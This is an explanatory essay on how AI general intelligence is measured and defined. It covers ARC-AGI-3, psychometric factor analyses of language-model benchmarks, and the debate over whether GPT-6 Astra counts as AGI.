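The ARC Prize Foundation calls its focus on moves an "opinionated decision". It argues that moves are a common measure for people and machines, and that counting them penalises blind trial and error. It also plots the cost of every run beside the score. Focusing on moves is reasonable when real actions take a lot of time or money, as in a laboratory where each experiment takes a week. Move counts measure overall efficiency less well, since two systems can make the same moves while one uses a thousand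 times as much computation.

Prior training is a more serious omission if the aim is to measure intelligence as Chollet defines it. His formula divides by priors as well as experience, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 score covers only experience within the game. The designers try to hold priors constant by building games from core knowledge. But a model may have read thousands of descriptions of puzzle games, and it has learned to program, a skill that Zeng and colleagues found useful for modelling the games. People also bring useful habits from other games. The score shows how few moves a system needs after training, but it is little evidence of how efficiently the system acquired the skills it starts with.

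### Beyond closed games

Even the third version of ARC-AGI tests a narrow class of problems. Each game has a fixed goal and a small set of controls, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result. A nurse learning a new ward or a manager taking over a failing project faces unclear goals, chance events and other people who adapt to what they do. ARC Prize acknowledges this and describes the games as closed and tightly bounded, without the real world's complexity and open-endedness.

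DiG-bench, another set of games, offers a limited check on whether Astra's ability extends beyond ARC-AGI. It uses short strings of letters, numbers and symbols instead of coloured grids, and the player must work out the rules behind them. In some games, the player also loses a life for each wrong answer. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum effort in a basic harness, and all 21 with Schema. So its skill does not depend on coloured grids. But these games all have hidden, fixed rules, and the results don't show how it would perform on the ward.

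ARC Prize calls Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, before any system had a near-perfect score, it said that such a score would not prove a system had reached AGI. This position is sensible because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and no set of 135 games could establish that. Failure is more informative, because a system that cannot learn a game that ordinary people learn in minutes lacks an ability they have.

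Chollet has proposed a different criterion, under which AGI has arrived once people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. This explains why the organisers keep replacing their tests. However, the criterion depends on the designers' ingenuity, and a year without a new test might only mean that they had run out of ideas. ARC Prize is considering how its next generation of benchmarks could test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Few ordinary people could do well at either, so such a test would lose the comparison with them that the series has relied on since 2019.

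## Whether broad knowledge predicts success on new problems

Puzzles and games that are new to a model are expensive to design, while knowledge exams are much easier to run. If a model's exam score reliably predicted how well it would learn something new, testers would hardly need to measure adaptability separately. Employers make a similar inference when they treat a good degree as a sign that someone will learn a new job quickly.

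### Why the inference works in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who score high on one mental test tend to score high on very different ones, a pattern now called the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation across a wide range of human tests at 0.45 to 0.50. A vocabulary test and a test of grid puzzles usually correlate at about this level. When psychologists combine several tests of each ability and correct for measurement error, the correlation between crystallised and fluid ability is often 0.6 or 0.7.

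The square of a correlation gives the share of the variance, or the differences between people, that two measures have in common. Even a correlation of 0.7 between vocabulary and reasoning scores would leave 51% of the variance in reasoning unexplained.

| Correlation | Shared variance | Best prediction for reasoning | Range for 95% of people with this vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 115 | 90 to 140 |
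| 0.7 | 49% | 121 | 100 to 142 |

A person with an exceptional vocabulary is probably above average at new puzzles, but could easily be ordinary at them.

Raymond Cattell explained the link with his investment theory, which holds that people build crystallised ability by using their fluid ability to learn. A child who spots patterns quickly gets more out of each lesson, and these gains add up over the years. Schooling, interest and effort also affect how much a child learns, so the correlation is far from perfect. Studies that follow people over time have given the theory mixed support. Learning may also improve fluid ability, since schooling seems to raise scores on reasoning tests.

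Even in people, broad knowledge becomes weaker evidence of the ability to solve new problems as they age. Performance on unfamiliar puzzles usually starts to decline in early adulthood, while vocabulary holds up for decades longer. A large vocabulary at 75 is therefore better evidence of how well someone used to learn than of how well they learn now.

A simplified version of investment theory shows what else the inference depends on. Suppose knowledge is the product of learning speed and the amount of material studied, so that

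log(knowledge) = log(speed) + log(material)

If speed and material are unrelated, the correlation between the logarithms of knowledge and speed is

r = s / √(s² + m²)

where s and m are the standard deviations of log(speed) and log(material). When the two vary equally, r is 0.71. When material varies ten times as much as speed, r falls to 0.10, and knowledge mostly reflects how much each learner has studied.

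People in the same country spend roughly similar amounts of time at school. But language models have trained on anywhere from billions to trillions of words, so their knowledge could differ enormously even if they learned at the same speed.

Applying the inference to machines requires three assumptions. The first is that models that know more also tend to do better on new problems. The second is that this correlation has a similar cause in machines and people; otherwise, it may not extend beyond the problems tested. The third is that the tests measure the same abilities in machines as in people, which psychologists call measurement invariance.

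### Correlations among language models

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded the test results of 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the models were near copies of each other, so the researchers kept only 591. They chose 12 tests, most made from parts of MMLU, and grouped them under four of the broad abilities in CHC theory: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge.

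| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between tests | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Variance due to the general factor | 40 to 50% | 66% |

Part of the difference comes from the tests. A model doesn't get tired, so testers can ask it thousands of questions, which reduces the effect of luck. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The 12 tests were also more alike than those in a full human assessment, since all used text and none measured spatial ability. But similarity cannot explain the whole gap, because people's scores on the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a widely used family of intelligence tests, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

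These results show that a model that does well on one text-based exam will probably do well on another. They are much weaker evidence about new problems, because none of the 12 tests measures fluid ability well. Ilić and Gignac used three tests for fluid ability, all with familiar kinds of question: GSM8K, some elementary mathematics questions from MMLU, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

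The correlations give another reason to doubt that the three fluid tests measure an ability distinct from knowledge. These tests correlate at an average of 0.74 with the three tests of specialist knowledge but at only 0.55 with each other. If they measured a distinct ability, they should correlate more strongly with each other. Ilić and Gignac found no separate factor for fluid reasoning. Their planned model with four abilities did not fit the data, and they ended up with a general factor plus a smaller one that combined specialist knowledge with reading. They call their fluid tests acceptable at best and recommend further research with better ones.

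Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so the type of task made little difference. However, Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period will show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ in performance on almost any task.

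### How the common factor changes over time

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tries to separate the effect of time from the rest of the correlation. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five of his main benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

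Krakauer used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variance as possible. This sum, called the first component, accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed only how far each model was above or below the line. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance in these differences, so general progress over time explains part of the common factor but not most of it.

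These percentages depend on the number of tests. If every pair of K tests correlates at r, the first component accounts for

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If five human tests all correlated with each other at 0.5, their common factor would explain 60% of the variance. The common factor among models is therefore stronger than the one among people, but the gap is smaller than the usual human figure of 40 to 50% suggests.

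Krakauer also analysed two periods separately. Each was short enough for the general rise in scores to matter little.

| Models | Number of models | Share of variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 19 | 90% |
| All models, after removing the time trend | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

He attributes the fall from 92% to 77% to developers specialising. In the first period, most took the same approach, building larger models and training them on more data. Later they diverged, for example by training models specifically for programming. In a third group, which included the first models to write out long chains of reasoning, the first component explained only 64% of the variance across four benchmarks.

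The small samples make this history uncertain. The third period had only four models, too few for a statistical test. With seven models in each of the other periods, one or two unusual models could account for much of the fall. Krakauer's significance tests confirm that each of those periods had a common factor, but they do not test whether it weakened. A separate test did detect a change in early 2024, but, as he acknowledges, it compared overlapping groups of models.

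He also argues that, apart from the general factor, specialised abilities compete with each other. After he removed the first component, scores on MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and scores on GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, but scores on GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. He takes the negative correlation as a sign that models gain on one benchmark at the expense of the other.

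Much of this apparent competition comes from the method. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so the remainders left after removing it must add up to nearly zero for each model, and if one is high, others have to be low. Five remainders that vary equally and add up to zero must have an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The two positive correlations are better evidence of specialisation, because the method tends to make correlations negative.

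### One general ability or many small ones

Spearman thought that scores on different tests correlate because the tests all draw on a single general ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without a general ability. He supposed that the mind has many small abilities and that each test draws on a large, random selection of them. Two tests then correlate because their selections overlap.

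Suppose there are 10,000 small abilities, all equally important and unrelated to each other. A vocabulary test draws on 6,400 of them and a grid test on 3,600. With random selections, they will share about 64% × 36%, or 2,304. The correlation between the tests is then

2,304 / √(6,400 × 3,600) = 0.48

A single general factor with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 gives the same correlation. In Thomson's model, any test that draws on a share *p* of the small abilities behaves as if it had a loading of √*p* on a general factor, so the correlations cannot show which account is right.

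However, the two accounts make different predictions about new problems. If Spearman is right about machines, improving a model's general ability will improve its performance on everything, including games nobody has invented yet. If Thomson is right, performance on a new problem will improve only if the problem draws on small abilities the model already has. A model that has learned to count, convert units and follow a recipe could use these skills in a new laboratory procedure, but they would be much less useful in a game whose controls it had to discover by experiment.

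On Thomson's account, broad knowledge can still help with new problems. A model with more small abilities is more likely to have the ones a problem needs, just as an experienced chemist learns a new technique faster than a beginner. But the benefit depends on how much the problem overlaps with what the model has already learned, so success on one new problem may not predict success on another.

### Model size, shared data and developers' budgets

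A common factor among machines could have causes with no close equivalent in investment theory, the most obvious being model size. Across 577 models, Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The biggest gains came below about ten billion parameters. Size alone accounts for less than a third of the variance in the factor, but larger models usually also get more training text and computing power, which the researchers lacked the data to include. Kearns also found a dominant factor that seemed to reflect model size.

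Suppose that knowledge correlates with success on new puzzles at 0.7, and that both correlate with model size at 0.8. The correlation between knowledge and puzzle-solving among models of the same size is then

(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.8²)) = 0.17

Knowledge would still help someone choose between a very small model and a very large one, but it would be nearly useless for choosing between two large ones. It would also stop being a useful guide if a developer increased a model's knowledge without making the model bigger, for example by adding textbooks to its training data.

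Shared training data could have a similar effect. Most developers train models on internet text, which includes legal judgments, chemistry lessons and computer programs. A model trained on more of this text will score higher in all three subjects, whether or not learning law helps with chemistry.

Developers could also produce a common factor by paying for improvements in every subject their customers care about. This could happen even if three laboratories trained their models separately for law, chemistry and programming, and nothing a model learned in one subject helped with another.

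| Laboratory's budget | Law | Chemistry | Programming | Unfamiliar game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| Medium | 60% | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| Large | 90% | 90% | 90% | 5% |

Scores in the three subjects correlate perfectly, so a statistician who saw only those scores would find a single general factor. But that factor would not predict performance on the game, because no laboratory had paid to improve it.

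Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this possibility the "contingent" world. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. AlphaGo, which could beat the best human Go players but do nothing else, suggested the contingent world. Early language models suggested the deep one, because training them to predict ordinary web text made them better at many language tasks than programs built specifically for those tasks.

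Some evidence comes from differences between models that a single score leaves out. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve that converts this number into an expected score. Two models with the same index therefore have the same expected score on every benchmark, even if one is better at mathematics and the other at programming.

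Epoch AI analysed the benchmark scores behind the index and found that the first component, whose large weights were all positive, accounted for about half the variance. This is much less than the 90% Krakauer found with five benchmarks. Many models had not taken every test, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the first component look stronger than it is.

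A second component was of borderline statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer or completing long practical tasks but comparatively weak at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Anthropic had focused on programming tasks that a model carries out on its own, and this had not made Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics.

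Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world. It sees stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on specialised training material for particular industries. This spending is not conclusive either, because material bought for accounting might also improve a model's legal work. A direct test would be whether the general component predicts scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for. But outsiders do not know what is in the training data, so they cannot be sure which benchmarks are unusual for a model.

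### Measurement invariance

A test is invariant between two groups if members with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

When psychologists use factor analysis, they check this by adding a starting level to the equation for a test score:

score = starting level + loading × factor + remainder

The starting level and the loading must both be the same in the two groups. Suppose that people's scores on a vocabulary test average 50 + 10 × ability, with ability in standard deviations from the human average. Suppose also that a language model's scores follow 90 + 2 × ability because it trained on several dictionaries. A model of average ability would score 90, but using the human equation would put its ability four standard deviations above the human average, higher than that of all but about one person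 in 30,000.

To test for invariance, researchers have to give models and people the same questions and compare the results question by question. Ilić and Gignac instead compared the general factor in models with published figures from people who had taken other tests. Both groups show a similar pattern of positive correlations, but that does not establish that a score means the same thing in each.

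The average scores in their study suggest that broad knowledge does not predict success on new problems. The models averaged 65% on American high-school history questions but only 18% on the school word problems in GSM8K. The history questions have four options each, and a standard correction for guessing lowers that score to 53%. Few adults who could answer that many of these questions would fail four out of five school word problems. The models of 2026 are far better at arithmetic, but Kelly and colleagues found that they still fail on simple pictures that hardly any adult would misread.

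A test can also measure different abilities in two models, which is a failure of measurement invariance. If one model has practised thousands of problems like those in GSM8K and the other has not, equal scores on GSM8K do not show equal reasoning ability. The usual statistical checks for invariance require many models of each kind, and outsiders rarely know which models have had such practice.

### Rating the demands of each question

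Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, rate how much each question demands of whoever answers it rather than comparing populations. They object that the factors researchers extract from such comparisons depend heavily on which models and benchmarks are included, and so quickly go out of date.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, following written descriptions of each level. The scales run from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and forming new concepts, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person to answer. Five people also rated a sample of the questions, and the ratings they agreed on were close to GPT-4o's.

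The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To keep other demands from distorting the result, they counted only questions in which no other demand had a higher rating. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, illustrates this measure's advantage over accuracy with a large Llama model from Meta. The model answered 62% of the relevant natural-science questions correctly, and its ability on the scale was 4.3. If a tester repeated the hardest questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

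The ratings also explain why one model can have very different scores on tests that all claim to measure reasoning. A small reasoning model that DeepSeek produced from Alibaba's Qwen had these results:

| Benchmark | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH, easy version | 61.8% |
| GPQA | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH, hard version | 13.3% |

The model did slightly worse on GPQA than on the easy version of OlymMATH, a collection of olympiad-style mathematics problems, because GPQA requires much more scientific knowledge, though less reasoning. The hard version of OlymMATH requires more reasoning than the easy one and about the same amount of everything else.

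Knowledge and reasoning also improved for different reasons. The models' abilities on the knowledge scales depended mainly on their size. Their abilities in logic, mathematics and forming concepts rose most in models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering. Some small models of this kind reasoned well for their size despite limited knowledge.

This is hard to reconcile with applying investment theory to language models. Cattell argued that people who reason better learn more, so their knowledge is evidence of the reasoning they used to acquire it. But a developer can train an existing model further on reasoning without adding much to its knowledge, or add knowledge by making the model bigger. The more freely developers can change one without the other, the weaker a knowledge score is as evidence of reasoning ability. However, the study covers only 15 models from three families,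 so it cannot show how closely the two abilities correlate across language models in general.

The ratings can also predict success on questions a model has not yet answered. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to estimate, from a question's ratings, whether a particular model would get it right. They then checked how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model had answered correctly than to one it had answered incorrectly. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time.

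| Questions to predict | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84% |
| Questions from tasks left out of the program's training | 81% |
| Questions from benchmarks left out of the program's training | 75% |

This shows that knowing a model's strengths in both knowledge and reasoning is useful. But the questions in the last two rows were new only to the program making the predictions, and the language models may have trained on many similar ones. GPT-4o rated how unlikely each question was to have appeared elsewhere, but unusual questions also tended to be more demanding in other ways, so the effect of novelty is hard to isolate. The benchmarks also contain few tasks that require a model to explore or learn as it goes.

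### Achievement or intelligence

Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai argued in 2024 that language models may have "artificial achievement" rather than artificial intelligence, which they define as a system's maximum capacity to complete a *novel* standardised task. On their view, a model that does well because it trained on similar tasks has shown achievement, much like a student who passes an exam after taking a good course.

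Gignac and Szodorai also use the term AGI in an unusual way. They apply it to the positive correlations among tests instead of a human level of performance, because psychologists find a general factor among people at every level of ability. By this definition, a group of weak models could show AGI. Ilić and Gignac chose the more neutral term "artificial general ability" for the factor they found. Krakauer describes their result as evidence of achievement, but Ilić and Gignac leave open whether it is.

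In 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy!, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed giving it a new set of IQ tests written by experts. He argued that IBM had built Watson for the quiz and that it would probably do badly on reasoning tasks. In an easier version of the challenge, engineers could add data and algorithms after learning what the tests involved. In a harder version, the machine could use only its existing programming, and Detterman would call it intelligent only if it passed this version.

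Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models have partly met Detterman's harder condition, because developers know they should not train on the benchmarks they use for evaluation. Their assessment is too generous for most published benchmarks, because practice on similar questions gives a model much of the preparation that Detterman wanted to rule out.

Other researchers reject the search for a hidden quality behind the scores. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should measure generality, which they define as a system's expected performance across a whole range of tasks:

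generality = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is the system's performance on task t, and Q describes how likely each task is to come up. This definition doesn't require assuming that intelligence is a single thing or that a fixed set of tasks captures it. Dhar and colleagues add that scores on the ARC-AGI tests are poor predictors of which models people prefer to use and how well models do at some practical tasks. This is a fair warning to anyone choosing a model for everyday work, but a test can measure learning well without predicting which answers people prefer.

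Achievement can be very good evidence of generality if the tasks are a fair sample. Suppose a tester draws 50 tasks at random from a large pool and a system passes them all. A system that could pass only 94% of the pool would have a 0.94⁵⁰ chance of doing this, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the system would pass at least 94% of the pool, without knowing how it solves them. An employer whose future tasks will come from the same pool has little reason to care whether the result counts as achievement or intelligence.

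The calculation does not apply to tasks outside the pool, and it fails if the developers knew which 50 tasks to prepare for. Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer prepares the robot for all three sports, one prepares for only the first two, and one looks for a general "athletic intelligence". The first robot does best, but it has already trained for polo, so its success does not show how it would perform in a sport it had not trained for. The researchers also argue mathematically that learning many tasks gives stronger guarantees about future ones, but their argument assumes that the future tasks come from the same source.

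How well broad knowledge predicts success can depend heavily on which new problems are chosen. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, leading models with very broad knowledge scored close to zero on it. Poor memory between moves accounted for part of this, but nobody could have predicted such low scores from the models' results on MMLU or GPQA.

Defenders of achievement could add such games to the pool, and a system that did well across the larger pool would deserve more credit for generality. The evidence would be even stronger if testers chose the tasks after the developers finished training the model, from a range of work too wide to prepare for.

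## One model judged by competing definitions

GPT-6 Astra had strong results on tests of both knowledge and adaptation when OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. Within days, two of the industry's most powerful executives said that AGI was here. Many researchers looked at the same results and disagreed, often because they defined AGI differently.

### Two announcements and the replies

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch that people might one day look back on Astra as the first AGI. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He also hedged, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*) and leaving readers to decide whether Astra qualified (The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has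 arrived*, 2026). Before the announcement, he had said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the previous model, Astra or the one after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and crediting Astra, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, answered within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, according to Fortune (2026). He plainly did, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, but that doesn't make his claim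 false. The bigger problem is that nobody can check the claim, because Huang didn't define AGI.

The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* on 10 September 2026. It notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted. Walsh, one of the experts quoted by Information Age, thinks there will probably never be a single test, because AGI is supposed to be general.

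Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and does only things Goertzel could do himself, though faster. This is a reason to doubt that Astra is superhuman, but it doesn't establish whether Astra can do everything Goertzel can, which a human standard would require.

### Results that belong to other models

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, and its comparison shows how easily a company's achievements can be credited to one model. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it. Astra therefore gets credit for the difficult work of checking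 the proof, but not for discovering it. The proof still needed independent scrutiny.

For the Turing test, the AGI Society cites evidence from earlier GPT models. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes a March 2025 study in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual people to be human. Astra would probably do at least as well, but newer models are not better at everything. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the company Artificial Analysis found Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests of customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents.

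Some of Astra's published figures also changed. Live Science reports that OpenAI gave news organisations a draft with an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, which became 99.9% on the live site. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, blamed such changes on "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. Both numbers match ARC Prize results, one at maximum reasoning effort and the other at high. Choosing the higher score made little difference here, but it could matter a great deal on a test where results vary more between runs.

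### What each definition implies for Astra

| Definition | Evidence from Astra | What is missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled expert knowledge | 57.2% on HLE with tools; 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Specialists' scores on the same questions, field by field | Broader than any one person; not shown to match a composite expert |
| An educated adult's range of abilities | Strong results in mathematics and unfamiliar games | Scores for all ten abilities, especially long-term memory | Not established |
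| Efficient learning of new skills | Fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | A measure of prior preparation; less predictable tasks | Excellent in closed games; not established in general |
| Almost any intellectual work on a computer | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0; 41.4% on AutomationBench | Comparison with workers across many occupations | Not met |
| Eight of the Marcus-Brundage tasks | Partial evidence on about half of them | Attempts at the tasks themselves | Not met |

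FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of extremely hard mathematics problems, so a score of 97.6% shows great depth in one field. HLE covers many fields, but even with tools Astra scored well below the ceiling of about 85% that the audits suggest for a composite expert. GPT-6.2 Astra's higher score on HLE-Diamond is not evidence about the September model, because both the model and the questions are different.

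Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-ability scores predate Astra. Astra would earn more points than GPT-5 if its skill at unfamiliar games carried over to their reasoning tests. Its memory score is harder to predict. If Astra keeps nothing between sessions without external tools, it can earn at most 90 of the 100 points it needs.

Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman about this gap and suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning. Brockman said it was a detail whether the model stores memory in its weights or as notes on a scratchpad. In his view, the important thing is whether the system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He added that notes had worked far better than anyone expected. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably give no credit for such notes.

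Astra earns the points for avoiding invented answers only if its hallucination rate is below 5%, and whether it qualifies can depend on the test used. OpenAI's internal tests put the rate at 4.2%, while Artificial Analysis put it at 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests with results this far apart cannot be measuring the same thing, so a grader would have to run the questions again.

Astra's case is strongest under Chollet's definition. ARC Prize argues that counting moves shows how much experience a system needed in a new environment, while most benchmarks measure only how much computation it used. Live Science reports that Astra took 51.7% fewer moves per level than people on average. But the count excludes the training that prepared Astra for the games, which Chollet's formula would include. His definition also makes intelligence a matter of degree, so even a perfect measurement would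 not establish where AGI begins. Walsh objects that ARC-AGI-3 tests only fluid ability and efficient adaptation.

The fourth row of the table comes from Brockman himself. Earlier in 2026, he said he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected AGI to have uneven abilities but to handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Astra failed more than half of AutomationBench, which tests multi-step business tasks across several applications, and more than a quarter of OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer. People would fail some of these tasks too, so the scores do not prove that Astra is worse than a typical worker. They do show that it did not yet meet Brockman's standard of handling almost any task of this kind.

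### Ten tasks and a threshold of eight

At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on what AI could do by the end of 2027. They chose ten very different tasks and, according to the AGI Society, would count success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality.

| Task | Closest evidence from Astra |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | No close equivalent among the benchmarks above |
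| Do the same for a new novel | No close equivalent among the benchmarks above |
| Write short biographies without invented facts | Fewer invented answers than GPT-5.6 Sol, at a disputed rate |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Near-perfect results on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are much simpler |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Praise from Harvey, a legal software company, in OpenAI's announcement |
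| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of technical work at the command line |
| Turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check | Formalised the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, by OpenAI's account |
| Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | No close equivalent among the benchmarks above |
| Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar | No close equivalent among the benchmarks above |
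| Make discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize | Solved five open Erdős problems over repeated attempts |

None of this evidence meets the conditions of any of the ten tasks. For example, Astra has formalised at least one difficult proof, but the task requires being able to formalise any proof in the literature. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum discussion, quotes Marcus as writing in reaction to the launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten.

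Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The list supports this, because three of the ten tasks require prize-winning work. Even a system that did the other seven would still have to write like a Pulitzer or Oscar winner or make a Nobel-level discovery. Hardly anyone has done even one of these, and a person who had would probably fail at several of the other tasks, such as formalising proofs or writing 10,000 lines of code. The list therefore sets a standard close to the combined abilities of several experts.

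This makes the list a demanding way to confirm AGI but a poor way to rule it out. Sceptics would find it hard to call a system narrow if it did eight of the tasks, but a system that did none might still have the general intelligence of an ordinary adult, who would also fail most of them. The list has an advantage over the September claims because its two authors fixed the tasks and the threshold nearly two years before Astra came out, so they could not adjust the standard to suit the result.

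### The argument that general intelligence had already arrived

Seven months before Astra, four researchers argued in Nature that language models were already generally intelligent. They were Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin and David Danks, who work on data science, and Leon Bergen, a linguist. Johnson and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describe their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

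1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. We infer this from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates.
3. We should judge machines by the same kind of evidence.
4. People make mistakes and no person can do everything, so general intelligence requires neither perfection nor universal ability. It also does not require a human-like mind.
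5. Leading language models have produced evidence at least as strong as the evidence we accept for people.
6. Leading language models therefore have general intelligence.

They sort the evidence into three levels. The first, which they compare to the Turing test, includes basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at an academic olympiad or solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is superhuman and includes revolutionary scientific discoveries. They say leading models had reached the first two levels and that requiring the third would exclude nearly everyone.

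The fourth premise is hard to reject, and the researchers use similar comparisons with people to answer other objections. They conclude that intelligence does not require physical skill because Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They compare a model that acts only on request to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only those who came with questions.

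The second and third premises are more open to objection. In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that the same behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence in a person and poor evidence in a machine. In his analogy, shoppers can tell by looking that an apple grew on a tree, but not once they know that someone has been making convincing fakes. He does not think this is a bias against machines, because a sound inference uses everything we know about how the behaviour came about.

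Bayes' rule makes the point precisely:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if intelligent) / P(evidence if not)

Suppose that one in 100 generally intelligent people could solve a set of olympiad problems, compared with one in 100,000 people who somehow lacked general intelligence. Solving the problems would then multiply the odds that a person is generally intelligent by 1,000. Now suppose that a machine trained on a huge number of similar problems would succeed 90% of the time if it were generally intelligent and 45% of the time if it were not. Its success would only double the odds. If we started from even odds in both cases, success should make us 99.9% confident that the person is generally intelligent but only 67% confident that the machine is.

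Evidence could still accumulate, as the four researchers say. Ten independent successes that each doubled the odds would multiply them by 1,024. But if the machine succeeded every time because its training covered the subject, the successes would not be independent, and ten might be little better evidence than one. Tests that training helps with less should therefore count for more. Astra's results on hidden games are better evidence in this respect than olympiad medals, so the argument is stronger for Astra than for the models it was written about.

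### Learning after training

Language models need far more data than children do to learn a language. According to a passage that Elisa Freschi quotes on Daily Nous, the four researchers reply that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level is "just as good a chess player" as one who reached it in one year. Under Chollet's definition, the faster learner would be more intelligent, so the comparison restates the disagreement without resolving it. Freschi thinks the enormous gap in data suggests that babies recognise patterns while models rely on the quantity of data, but slow learning can also involve finding patterns.

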